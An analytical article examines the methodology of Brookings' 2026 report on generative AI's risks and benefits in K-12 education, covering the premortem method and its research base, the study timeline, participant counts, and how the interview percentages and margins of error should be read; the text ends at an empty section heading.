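# How the Brookings 2026 Global Study of AI in K-12 Education Was Designed

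## What Brookings studied, who did the work and when

The Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *A New Direction for Students in an AI World: Prosper, Prepare, Protect* on January 14, 2026. Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report, which examines what harm generative AI might do to children's education and what people could still do to prevent it. They drew on 505 participants in 50 countries, more than 400 published studies and a panel of experts. They conclude on the report's web page that "at this point in its trajectory" the risks of using generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits".

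The first half of that sentence limits the claim to the way children, schools and companies were using the technology in 2025, and the report goes on to argue that there is still time to change course. The wording varies between documents. Brookings' *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026), a brief that followed in March, refers to "potential risks" overshadowing the benefits. The official Chinese summary, Brookings' *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), keeps the reference to the current trajectory but says that AI's effects on students clearly do more harm than good, which implies that the harm is already happening. The headline of the NPR story, Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), has no time limit, although the reporter included "currently" in the first sentence. Brookings should be held to the hedged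 English version.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, code or video in response to a request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the example most people know. By August 2025 it had some 700 million users, many of them students, according to Brookings. But the study reaches well beyond chatbots. In the slides with which they present it, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, in *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, list seven kinds of product:

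- planning and productivity tools for teachers
- adaptive learning systems for students
- general-purpose chatbots
- assistive technologies for people with disabilities
- administrative systems for institutions
- specialized academic tools
- companion platforms, where the user chats with an artificial friend

It is not always clear what belongs on this list. Schools had adaptive software and administrative systems long before ChatGPT. The slides also include intelligent tutoring systems among the sources of AI's benefits, although Brookings noted in 2024 that such tutors had used elements of AI for years. A benefit that the study attributes to "AI" therefore did not necessarily come from a chatbot.

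K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. The study covers people under 18, which leaves out universities, but it includes their use of AI outside school. Much of what worries Burns and colleagues happens at home, on a phone, with no teacher involved. "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are," one member of the study's steering committee remarked, and the surveys that Burns and colleagues collected support this. In the United States, 91% of 13- to 17-year-olds in one 2025 survey had used generative AI in their personal lives. In Britain, 67% of those aged 13 to 18 had used it, and in Argentina, 58% of those aged 9 to 17 had used ChatGPT by 2024. The surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so their figures can't be compared directly.

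### The task force and its backers

The Center for Universal Education is part of Brookings' program on the global economy and development. Its experts come from 25 countries and work with partners in more than 70, mostly on improving school systems and on ties between schools and families. Winthrop directs the center and leads its Global Task Force on AI in Education, which the center launched in September 2024 during the UN General Assembly meetings in New York.

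The task force was meant to consider AI's possible harms earlier than educators had considered those of smartphones and social media. Its method was a premortem, an exercise that assumes a project has already failed and works backward to the causes. Brookings' October 15 announcement, *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI* (2024), describes how educators welcomed the smartphone as a cheap portable computer before they began to worry about distraction and depression. In *An AI Premortem* (2026), Punya Mishra, an education technology scholar and member of the task force, admits that he and others were so busy working out how to use social media in class that they gave little thought to what it might do to society.

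On the task force's page, Brookings describes the members as a mix of education leaders and AI experts. They came from governments, international bodies, businesses, charitable foundations, civil society, teachers' organizations, and local networks of students and families. Brookings doesn't name them there, but Mishra is identifiable because he wrote about his part in the work.

It is also a little unclear whose conclusion Brookings published in January. The task force's page attributes the finding to the task force, but the report's page carries Brookings' standard notice that each publication represents the views of its authors alone. Mishra thanks the five lead authors for "orchestrating and conducting the work", so they probably did the research and writing, while the task force's members took part in the premortem and advised. One of the five, Karim, was a first-year student at the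 University of Virginia when the report came out, and Brookings presented her at the launch as the report's student co-author.

Brookings discloses less about the study's funding. On the report's page, it thanks "a diverse array of funders" in a general notice but names none. The best-documented support for the center as a whole is a four-year, $24 million grant from the LEGO Foundation, the Danish toymaker's philanthropic arm. Brookings (2023) announced the grant, the largest in its history, in February 2023. The grant period covers the whole AI study, but the announcement ties the money to the center's general strategy, so it is unclear whether the grant paid for this project.

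The task force included people from business, and the researchers consulted technology developers and funders. Winthrop advises corporations, governments, foundations and international institutions on education, according to her staff profile, Brookings' *Rebecca Winthrop*. It is unclear from the task force's page and the report's page whether a company that builds AI models sat on the task force or paid for any of the work. This matters because several of the recommendations concern what such companies should build and what schools should buy from them. The published text shows little sign of a wish to please the industry. In Brookings' *AI’s future for students is in our hands*, a commentary on the findings, the center writes of protecting children from for-profit companies whose business depends on students' data and attention.

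### The timeline

The task force's page and the authors' slides give different schedules for the project. Each schedule includes stages missing from the other, and their end dates for the fieldwork differ by a month.

| Stage | Task force page by Brookings | Slides by Burns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task force launches | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Premortem exercises begin | not listed | December 2024 |
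| Interviews, focus groups, consultations | January to October 2025 | January to September 2025 |
| Review of published studies | January to October 2025 | not listed |
| Delphi panel | not listed | June to August 2025 |
| Analysis and key findings | June to September 2025 | not listed |
| Steering committee comments on a draft | not listed | September 2025 |
| Writing of the final report | October to December 2025 | not listed |
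| Publication | January 14, 2026 | January 2026 |

The Delphi panel in the table was a group of experts whom the researchers questioned in repeated rounds.

The schedules show that the stages overlapped a good deal. Analysis began in June, when at least three months of fieldwork remained and the Delphi panel was only starting. The steering committee had a draft with recommendations in September. If the October date for the end of fieldwork is right, some of the last conversations took place after the main conclusions had been drafted. Researchers who work with interviews often let early findings shape later questions, and this is not improper. But it means the researchers developed their conclusions while they were still collecting evidence, rather than by running a test they had fixed in advance.

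The schedules also help explain why Brookings has variously described the project as lasting two years, 18 months and one year. Two years was the plan in the October 2024 announcement. The 18 months on the task force's page is the time from launch to publication, about sixteen months, rounded up. "Yearlong", on the report's page, fits the period from the first interviews in January 2025 to publication the following January. In the Brookings podcast *Do AI's risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools?* (Winthrop, Swisher and Karim, 2026), Winthrop likewise says her team had been running the premortem "for the last year". Only the notice of the launch event (Brookings, 2026) is hard to reconcile with the dates. It refers to more than a year of consultations, focus groups and interviews, but both schedules show these taking nine or ten months.

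### What the study asked

The research questions changed between the announcement and the report. In October 2024 Brookings wanted to know what risks generative AI poses to children's "education, learning, and development from early childhood through secondary school". It then asked what people, "knowing these risks", could do differently to harness the opportunities. The final wording, which AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part I* quotes from the report, is about "potential negative risks" to "the education of children and youth". The second question now begins "Assuming these potential risks" and asks how to prevent them while getting the most out of AI's benefits. (In their slides the authors split this second question in two, one about mitigating risks and one about harnessing benefits, so some accounts of the study have three questions.)

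Some of these changes are only to the wording. The first question no longer includes the words "learning" and "development", but the study still discusses at length children's cognitive, social and emotional growth and their use of AI companions. Early childhood did become less prominent, since the slides describe the population as school-aged children and youth.

The later wording replaces "knowing" with "assuming", which more accurately describes what a premortem can do. A premortem lets researchers plan for risks they find plausible without first establishing that those risks exist or how large they are.

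The headline is about whether the risks are greater than the benefits, but no version of the study's question includes that comparison. Every version is about how to harness the benefits, which can be studied without measuring how large they are. Winthrop's phrasing on the podcast, whether we are headed in the right direction, is closer to the eventual verdict. Still, Brookings arrived at the comparison between risks and benefits during the study, and it needs its own argument.

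Brookings also started from three premises, which it says shaped the study's findings and recommendations. The first is that children's learning depends on relationships and on cognitive, social and emotional growth together. The second is that schools serve social, civic and economic purposes as well as academic ones. The third is that technology does not improve education merely by being introduced. The first two widen the inquiry, so a tool that raised test scores but left children lonelier would not count as a plain success. The third is a reasonable lesson from earlier classroom technology, but it also means the researchers began with some suspicion of AI.

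### What kind of evidence this is

Burns and colleagues say they aim to "start a conversation" and "not be the definitive word on AI's impact". They acknowledge, in passages that also appear in Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education*, that little rigorous evidence follows students over time, and that nobody, including the makers of AI, can predict its dangers or benefits with complete accuracy. Brookings adds that new developments were bound to make some of the material out of date by the time it appeared. Because the field was so young, the center focused on the lived experience of children and the adults around them.

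The researchers were cautious about the evidence but still made 12 recommendations, which are the study's main practical output. These are grouped under the headings Prosper, Prepare and Protect and addressed to governments, companies, schools, families and others. The study urges each of these groups to adopt at least one within three years. Such precautions can be sensible before the facts are known, but how reliable the underlying finding is depends on how the researchers reached it.

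Burns and colleagues list interviews, focus groups, consultations, a Delphi panel and a literature review as the methods of their Brookings study, and none of these tests what a child has learned. Asking people shows what they have noticed, believe or fear. For example, the teacher who blogs as fitzyhistory (2026), in *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*, cites a finding from the 164-page report that only 3% of 303 teachers in the United States and India reported not using AI in an internal Brookings survey. This shows what those teachers do, but not whether their students learn more or less as a result. A literature review collects what other researchers have found, so it inherits the strengths and faults of their studies, and its balance depends on which studies the reviewers picked. Measuring outcomes means testing children and comparing those who had the technology with those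 who did not, or had it later. Brookings cites a study of this kind on mobile internet by the economists Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper, who used results from 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries and found that the spread of 3G between 2000 and 2018 lowered scores in mathematics, reading and science.

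## The premortem: starting from the assumption that AI in schools has failed

On the task force's page, Brookings describes the premortem as the frame for both the members' meetings and the research. Assuming failure is a good way to identify possible harms but a much weaker way to judge how worried to be about them, which is the subject of Brookings' headline finding.

### The steps, with an example

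In Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success*, a commentary on the method, the center describes a thought experiment for a team. It opens with a date and a premise: "It's (2035). Our innovation, product, or project has failed. Why?" The team then works through these steps:

1. Members brainstorm possible causes of the failure.
2. They discuss how and why each cause might have arisen.
3. They group the causes into categories.
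4. They work backward from 2035 to the present and pick out the most critical risks.
5. They choose actions that would begin to address those risks now.

Suppose, in an example that does not come from Brookings, that a school district gives its 13-year-olds a chatbot to help with math homework. The planning team imagines that it is 2035 and the district's students are worse at algebra than before. One teacher suggests that the chatbot gave full solutions to anyone who asked twice. Another says that all the homework came back perfect, so she couldn't tell who didn't understand the material. A parent says he stopped sitting down with his daughter in the evenings because he thought the chatbot was giving her enough help. The finance officer points out that the district cut after-school tutoring to pay for the license.

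The team sorts these causes under product, teaching, home and budget. Working backward, they notice that homework grades had become meaningless within the first few months, but the bad exam results came years later. They rank the meaningless grades first because they hid the other problems. After this hour of work, the district decides to hold a ten-minute paper quiz every Friday, limit the chatbot to hints and keep the tutors for another year.

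### Klein's article and the 30% figure

The psychologist Gary Klein brought the method to business readers in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2007. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a version that is shorter and a little stricter than Brookings'. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including ones that would normally seem impolitic to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterward, the manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

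Klein's best example comes from a project to improve the software military planners use for air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People at the meeting already had the useful knowledge, and the exercise made them feel free to share it.

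Brookings describes the team brainstorming, but Klein has participants write in silence first. They commit to their own views before hearing anyone else's, whereas a group that talks from the start can settle on the first few worries it hears.

Klein's evidence came from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. Klein wrote that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

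Jason Collins, in *The premortem*, compared Klein's sentence with the original result. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons, so their result doesn't support the word "correctly", which Klein added. A longer list may contain more of the true causes or more padding.

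Brookings uses the term "prospective hindsight" in its commentary but does not repeat the 30% figure. The corrected finding is still relevant to its study, because if assuming an outcome leads people to produce more explanations for it, then a premortem's long list of harms is partly a product of the instructions, and its length is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### Later experiments

Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin, and few of the experiments test whether the method finds the right risks. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), presented at a conference on crisis response, reports one of the better-known tests. By Collins's account, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered students' confidence in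 it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

Klein was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent test of his method. They also measured confidence rather than accuracy. Lower confidence helps people who were too sure of a plan but misleads those who had judged it about right.

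A decade later, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, added a comparison with imagining success. They showed 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach, under which everyone had five days to change their email password or lose access. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, others imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the other two. The effect was 0.81 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), which psychologists usually call large, but its true size is very uncertain because the groups averaged fewer than 20 students. The students who imagined success did not differ significantly from the control group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the researchers found no significant difference between those who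 did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups.

The best support for the premortem comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They recruited 101 experienced program managers and engineers, assigned them at random to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced them. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at spotting the unlikely but serious problems that had gone unnoticed in the historical case behind the exercise.

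The participants' reasons could be roughly checked against what had actually happened, so this experiment gives better evidence than the 1989 study about whether such reasons are correct. It supports Brookings' use of the method to find risks. The results may not carry over to the schooling of children in 50 countries, though, because the experiment concerned a torpedo fuse and its participants were professionals working in their own field.

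*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the largest set of tests, with less encouraging results. Gandhi, working with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, ran three preregistered studies and one pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced participants' overconfidence, but it also led them to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than the other groups to improve their results.

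Teachers or officials explaining how AI failed might likewise put too much blame on the technology and too little on their own schools. The Brookings study seems to have avoided the worst of this. Its explanation of why students hand their thinking to a chatbot includes the "transactional nature of schooling", in which children complete assignments to get grades.

### Why Brookings chose the method

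Brookings has two main psychological reasons for starting with failure. The first is overconfidence. People who share goals and experiences tend to overrate their chances and dismiss information that doesn't fit. The second is social desirability bias, the habit of giving answers that one's group will approve of, which may keep a doubter quiet among people excited about a new technology. When the leader asks everyone to assume the project has failed, people can explain why without sounding disloyal, and nobody can dismiss a concern by saying it could never happen.

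The experience with social media seems to have mattered more than either. "We've seen this movie before," Winthrop said in a webinar, AI for Education's *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners*, adding that people who understood child development had not been involved when social media took shape. In its 2024 announcement, Brookings also recalled that Thomas Edison expected electricity to free women from housework and did not foresee that it would add new chores, such as vacuuming. The Edison story supports caution, but it also shows a limit of premortems, since a group that met in 1880 to imagine the failures of electric light would probably not have foreseen those chores either.

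Brookings concedes much of this in its commentary on the method. It says that AI changes too fast for anyone to predict its path with confidence. It also says that people tend to assume that what hasn't happened yet can't happen, expect future problems to look like past ones, and are drawn to new technology and overestimate its benefits. Even after a good premortem, it warns, governments and schools may do nothing. Brookings thinks the greatest difficulty is that educators are optimists by temperament and find it unnatural to begin by assuming failure.

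These are all ways of missing a danger or failing to act on one. Brookings does not list the opposite error, in which a group assumes failure, finds plausible reasons for it and comes away thinking failure more likely than it is. The tendency to expect yesterday's problems could also produce that error. Several of the harms in the Brookings slides, such as loneliness, addictive design and data harvesting, are familiar from the debate about social media. They may well be real with AI too, especially in companion apps, but researchers who set out to avoid a repeat of social media were likely to find some of the same harms.

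### From one team to 50 countries

Klein's exercise is for a team with one plan, one manager, and a shared idea of success. AI in education has none of these. For the military software, failure meant that planners would wait hours for results they needed quickly. For AI in schools, it could mean lower test scores, lonelier children, a wider gap between rich and poor, or wasted money. A parent in one country and an official in another could both accept that AI had "failed" by 2035 and have quite different events in mind. Their answers form a broad catalog of possible harms, which is useful for writing recommendations, but they don't measure any one failure.

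The participants also know different kinds of things. The man who worried about the laptops knew the equipment. A teacher knows what her students are doing with chatbots this year but not what companies will be selling in 2035. When she explains an imagined failure, she combines testimony about the present with a guess about the future, and a researcher has to work to separate the two.

A project team also loses very little if a worry turns out to be groundless, but when a think tank publishes such a worry, a government may act on it, and some children could lose things that help them. Winthrop gave two examples of such help in the webinar. Children with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech, have used synthetic copies of their own voices to communicate in class. Girls in Afghanistan, whom the Taliban have banned from secondary school, follow the national curriculum through short lessons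 that exiled teachers adapt with AI and send over WhatsApp. The Brookings report doesn't propose ending either use, but a reader who saw only the headline might want to.

The timing of the exercise is also different. Koller and Lovallo, who write about business decisions, place the premortem after the decision to proceed. In their view, it should reduce a project's risks, not reopen the question of whether to do it. In one way this suits AI in education, since hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT and no school board could reverse that. A premortem was a sensible way to ask what safeguards children need. But an overall judgment that the risks overshadow the benefits is closer to reopening the decision, and the Brookings authors needed other evidence to reach it.

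### Does the method tilt the search toward harms?

The team in the homework example would have produced the same list of causes whether the chatbot's real chance of failure was 5% or 60%, because the procedure doesn't require the team to estimate it. Brookings' version, unlike Klein's, includes a ranking of risks, but people can agree on which risk is most critical without saying how likely it is. The Uncertainty Project, which publishes guides to decision-making, includes an optional stage in which the team estimates the probability of each bad outcome, perhaps through a small Delphi exercise. Brookings did run a Delphi panel, but neither its description of the premortem nor its slides mention such estimates.

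Assuming an outcome may also make it seem more likely. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that telling people an event had occurred raised the probability they assigned to it in retrospect, whether or not the report was true. His subjects were largely unaware of this effect. Participants in a premortem know that the failure is imaginary, which probably weakens the effect, so his finding is only suggestive about premortems.

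The other half of the objection is that nobody seems to have searched equally hard for successes. Kellogg (2012), Northwestern University's business school, reports that the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs suggest correcting hindsight bias by explaining how outcomes that didn't happen could have happened. The equivalent here would be a second exercise in which the team assumes that it is 2035 and AI has made schools much better, then explains why. Keysor and colleagues call this a "promortem", and Gandhi calls it a "preparade". Brookings does not mention one in its account of the method. It might not have restored the balance, since imagining success had no clear effect on confidence in the small experiment by Keysor and colleagues. But it would have given Brookings a list of benefits that people had worked as hard to produce as the list of harms.

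Brookings's slides list six broad benefits and six broad risks, but under those headings are about 14 specific benefits and about 28 specific harms. Brookings may have looked harder for harms, or AI may have more ways to hurt children than to help them. The counts alone can't settle which explanation is right.

Part of the authors' reply is strong. They argue that education already leans toward enthusiasm for technology. In their commentary on the method, they cite large public investments in classroom technology that failed, often because officials gave little thought to teaching or possible harm. If enthusiasts usually control the discussion, a method that favors doubters may bring it closer to the truth.

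This works only if the participants were already too optimistic, and by about as much as the method corrects. Brookings' own evidence on that is mixed. In its 2024 announcement, Brookings wrote that discussion of phones in much of the world had become overwhelmingly about their harms. Educators who had lived through that argument were probably warier of AI in 2025 than their predecessors had been of the iPhone in 2007. Klein also found people overinvested when they were part of a team defending its own project, but the interviewees weren't in that situation.

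The researchers also asked about benefits. The presenter's notes to the slides describe the research questions as "what could go wrong, what could go right", and the examples from Afghanistan and of children with aphasia show that the researchers found real benefits and took them seriously. Since the premortem didn't keep benefits out of the study, it is fairer to criticize the researchers for not putting benefits and risks through the same procedure.

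The National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), which summarizes an outside review by William Penuel of the University of Colorado Boulder, calls the report useful for anticipating both benefits and harms. It adds that the report does not systematically weigh the evidence by quality or type. Both points are roughly what one would expect of a successful premortem.

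### Whether interviewees heard the failure premise

All this matters less for the interviews if the researchers asked neutral questions. The slides, the task force's page and the commentary on the method don't include the interview questions, so it is unclear whether they were neutral. Brookings says that the premortem "shapes the questions" the task force was exploring and guides its research. This could mean that interviewers asked people to assume that AI in schools had failed, or only that the researchers had the premortem in mind when they chose their topics.

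The slides support the second reading, since their timeline lists the premortem exercises and the interviews as separate stages. The quotations from participants also include plenty of praise for AI. One teacher called it "my favorite colleague", and another was "blown away" by a program that marked an exam and showed the student what to work on next. People who had just been asked to assume that AI had failed would be less likely to praise it, though an interviewer could have asked about benefits afterward.

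So the task force probably did the premortem and the interviewees answered more open questions, but the published descriptions don't make this clear. This affects how to interpret any count of the harms and benefits that participants mentioned. Answers to neutral questions would show roughly what was on people's minds, but if interviewers asked people to explain a failure, the number of harms would mostly reflect the question.

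## Interviews with students, teachers and parents

Brookings interviewed 117 teachers, 68 students and 41 parents, 226 people in all. Their answers are the study's most direct evidence of how children use AI and what teachers and parents think of it. Journalists have repeated several percentages from these interviews as if they described students everywhere. The interviews are good evidence that certain things happen to some children, and they sometimes show why, but they can't show how common those things are.

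### How many people took part

Brookings' slides give a headline of "505 participations from 50 countries" and then a number for each method.

| Method | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Students, parents and educators | 226 |
| Focus groups | Experts | 71 |
| Consultations | Stakeholders | 232 |
| Delphi panel | Education leaders and AI specialists | 21 |

These add up to 550, which is 45 more than the stated total of 505. On the report's web page, Brookings treats the Delphi panel as separate from the roughly 500 people it spoke to. Without the panel, the sum is 529, which is still 24 too many.

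The most likely explanation is that the table counts some people twice. A school leader who joined a focus group in March and a consultation in June would appear in both rows but only once in a count of people. Twenty-four such repeats would bring 529 down to 505. The presenter's notes refer to "over 500 participants" and Brookings' Chinese summary to 505 respondents, so "participations" is probably loose wording for people. If Brookings did count occasions, as the word suggests, the rows should add up to the headline figure exactly. Brookings doesn't explain the gap in any of these documents, and someone may have updated one number and not the others. The chart of risks in the slides, for example, has 72 experts, one more than the focus groups had.

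The gap is under 5% of the total and unimportant. It matters more that the researchers interviewed fewer than half of the 505 participants. *About AI and Kids* (2026), a Center for Humane Technology article reposted on a blog, refers to "more than 500 interviews", which is over twice the actual number. The researchers interviewed 68 students, about 13% of the participants, although the other people they consulted may have included more students.

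The internal survey of 303 teachers was separate from the interviews, which included 117 teachers. fitzyhistory reports that 27% of the surveyed teachers were "beginning to explore" AI, 37% were trying a few things, 34% used it regularly in their practice, 24% had created AI activities and 17% trained or supported colleagues. These figures add up to 139%, so teachers could evidently choose more than one answer. Readers can easily confuse the survey with the interviews because reporters often write that Brookings "surveyed" the people it interviewed.

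### Who they were and how Brookings found them

The study involved 505 people in 50 countries, or about ten per country. On average, the researchers interviewed between four and five people per country, including fewer than two students. The 41 parents came from at most 41 countries, so the researchers interviewed no parents in at least nine. Piedmont Exedra's report that researchers interviewed students, parents and teachers in 50 countries can therefore be true only of the three groups taken together.

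These samples are too small to compare countries. Suppose Brookings had picked ten people at random in Kenya and five of them were worried about AI. The 95% margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way, so the true figure for Kenya could be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths. A proper comparison requires samples like those of UNICEF (2026), which worked with the polling company Ipsos to run nationally representative household surveys in ten countries. Each survey covered about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents. The share of children who had ever used AI ranged from 18% to 50% across the countries. Differences of that size matter a good deal to a global conclusion about AI's harms, and interviewing ten people per country could not reveal them.

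Brookings' summary, slides and web page for the report don't explain how the researchers recruited participants, handled consent, or recorded and coded the answers. They also don't list the 50 countries, the interview languages, the students' ages or the questions. Any of these details could change how readers interpret the results.

Recruitment probably matters most. The center has many partners abroad, and its task force includes student and family networks, so the researchers may well have found many interviewees through people they already knew. That would make this a purposive sample, in which researchers choose participants for what they know or represent instead of drawing them at random from a population. Purposive sampling is fine in an interview study, provided readers know about it. CRPE (2026), an American center for research on public education, describes its own study of AI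 in education as exploratory and explains that it used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others, and selected people for their knowledge of the subject. Readers can therefore see that people with no interest in AI are missing from CRPE's study. Readers of the Brookings study have to guess who is missing, but it is most likely families with poor internet access and parents too busy to talk to a researcher.

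The language of the interviews would also affect this, because in many countries only a privileged few students can discuss AI in English. At least some interviews seem to have taken place in other languages. One parent quoted in the slides worries that their son might come to trust an AI platform more than them "as a space of confidence", which looks like a literal translation of the Spanish *espacio de confianza*.

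"Under 18" covers both a child learning to read and a student about to leave school. The only student whose level of schooling is clear was in secondary school and summed up the experience as "memorize, recite, forget". *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, a blog post by a high school English teacher, reproduces the passage of the report containing that line. Young children can't easily describe how a chatbot affects their concentration. If most of the 68 students were teenagers, the study has little direct testimony from primary school pupils, and its claims about them depend on adults. Researchers also normally need a parent's permission to interview a child, and parents who give it may monitor their children's use of AI more closely than parents who don't.

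### What each group worried about

The report includes a chart of the risks that each group raised. The table below gives the figures reported by fitzyhistory and Piedmont Exedra, with a dash where neither gives a figure.

| Risk | Students (68) | Parents (41) | Teachers (117) | Experts (72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to cognitive development | 65% | 46% | 44% | 18% |
| Harm to social and emotional development | 7% | – | nearly 20% | – |
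| Loss of trust | – | – | 16% | – |
| Threats to safety | – | 3% | 6% | 27% |

Students were the group most concerned about AI's effect on thinking. "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain," one told the researchers. Others said they could no longer start their homework without AI. According to AVID Open Access, students generally thought it was fine for teachers to plan lessons with AI but disliked getting AI feedback and grades, which made them feel they weren't worth the teacher's time.

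Teachers shared the worry about thinking, sometimes in stronger terms. "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems," said one, whom Roytburg (2026) quoted at the top of her *Fortune* article, *‘Students can’t reason’*. Teachers also described students who couldn't recall what was in the work they had handed in. Their other concerns included whether they could still believe that a student had written an essay. They had seen benefits as well, and told the researchers that AI could adapt a reading passage for a student still learning the language and help a student get past writer's block. One teacher with many neurodivergent students said these students found AI useful for planning and structure, and liked being able to ask as many questions as they wanted.

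Only the experts put safety, which includes privacy and data harvesting, above cognitive harm. fitzyhistory takes this to mean that experts see dangers that parents and teachers aren't tracking. That seems right, and the other groups' answers also depend partly on what they can observe. Teachers read students' essays and parents see their children talking to a phone, but neither group is likely to notice what a company does with the transcript. A low figure for safety among parents is therefore weak evidence that their children are safe.

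The gap over emotional harm is harder to interpret. Nearly one in five teachers worried about students' well-being, while 7% of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. Brookings offers two explanations, which Piedmont Exedra reports: students may not be emotionally dependent on chatbots, or they may lack "the self-reflective capacity" to notice that they are. Both are possible, but the second would fit almost any result, because frequent mentions of emotional harm would have counted as evidence of it and rare mentions may be read as a symptom. The second explanation is also hard to reconcile with the 65%, which commentators have treated as a sign of how well students understand themselves. Both numbers could have more ordinary explanations. A teenager may not want to tell an adult researcher about a relationship with a chatbot, but can repeat "AI makes you lazy" without embarrassment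 after hearing it from teachers.

### What the percentages count

Accounts of the report disagree about what the 65% is a percentage of. *About AI and Kids* describes it as a share of "student responses". Futurism's *New Study Finds AI in Schools Is Undermining Kids’ Social and Intellectual Development* describes it as a share of students, and fitzyhistory as the share who named cognitive harm as the primary risk. These claims differ because a student who mentions cheating, privacy and forgetting things gives three responses but is one person and has at most one primary concern.

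The percentages seem more likely to be shares of responses than of people. If they were shares of people, each should correspond to a whole number of participants. The students' 65% does, since 44 of 68 is 64.7%. But the parents' 3% for safety does not, because one parent out of 41 is 2.4% and two are 4.9%. The experts' 27% does not either, because 19 out of 72 is 26.4% and 20 is 27.8%. Assuming that fitzyhistory copied the chart correctly, the percentages must have some other base. Some participants may have named no risk, which would make the base smaller, or the researchers may have counted responses, which would usually make it larger.

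The teachers' column is also consistent with a count of responses. Its four figures add up to about 85%, leaving about 15% for the chart's other two risks, dependence and inequality. If the researchers had counted every teacher who mentioned each risk, the column could easily have totaled more than 100%, as the answers to the teacher survey did.

If these are shares of responses, the chart shows how often each group mentioned each risk relative to the others, not how worried the group was. A group that talked mostly about thinking would have low figures for other risks, such as privacy, even if its members cared about them a great deal. The experts' 18% might only mean that they named a wider range of risks. It would also be wrong to say that 65% of the students worried about their own thinking, since a few talkative students could have given many of the responses.

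Even if the 65% were a share of people, it would be imprecise. With 68 students chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 11 points, giving a range from 54% to 76%. Chance is unlikely to explain the wide gap between the students' 65% and the experts' 18%, so these two groups probably did answer differently. But that is much weaker evidence about students in general than about these students and experts.

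### The split between harms and benefits

Trade publications covering the study have also reported a broader split, with 56% of responses naming harms and 44% naming benefits. Brookings' slides and summary don't include this split, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is accurate, little can be concluded from it.

Suppose that it came from the 298 people in the risk chart, who are the 226 interviewees and the 72 experts. If they were independent of one another, and Brookings had drawn them at random from everyone with a stake in children's education, the 95% margin of error would be

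1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 298) ≈ 0.056,

or about 5.6 percentage points. The true share of harms would then probably lie between 50.4% and 61.6%. So even under ideal conditions the result would only just show that harms were in the majority.

The participants were not independent. People in a focus group hear one another's answers, and classmates or colleagues share the same school policy and often the same anecdotes, so each additional person adds less new information than a stranger would. If the 298 had come in clusters of six, with a weak correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same cluster, the margin of error would grow to about 6.9 points, and the range would include an even split. Counting several responses from one person has a similar effect.

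Brookings also doesn't appear to have chosen interviewees at random. This is the bigger problem, because the margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for bias in how people were chosen. If the researchers' contacts were more worried or more excited about AI than other people, interviewing another thousand contacts would shrink the calculated margin without reducing that bias.

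The total also depends on how many people the researchers interviewed in each group. Teachers were 39% of the 298, experts 24%, students 23% and parents 14%, and these shares don't match any real population. In a made-up example, if harms were 45% of what teachers mentioned, 75% of what parents mentioned and 60% for everyone else, the total would be 56%. With the same answers from each group but 117 parents and 41 teachers, it would be 64%. The real figures for cognitive harm shift in a similar way. The average weighted by group size is 43%, but it rises to 51% without the experts.

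It also isn't clear what counted as a "response". A teacher might say that AI saves her work on Sundays, that half her class copies from it, and that she no longer trusts their essays. She has named one benefit and two harms, but she might still hate to lose it. The totals also depend on how finely the answers are divided. The complaint about copying could count once, as cheating, or three times, under cognitive offloading, declining writing skills and lost trust. The slides have about twice as many specific harms as benefits, so a coder who used them as categories would have had more ways to record a harm. Researchers usually check for this kind of problem by having two people code the same interviews separately and reporting how often they agree.

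### What the interviews are good for

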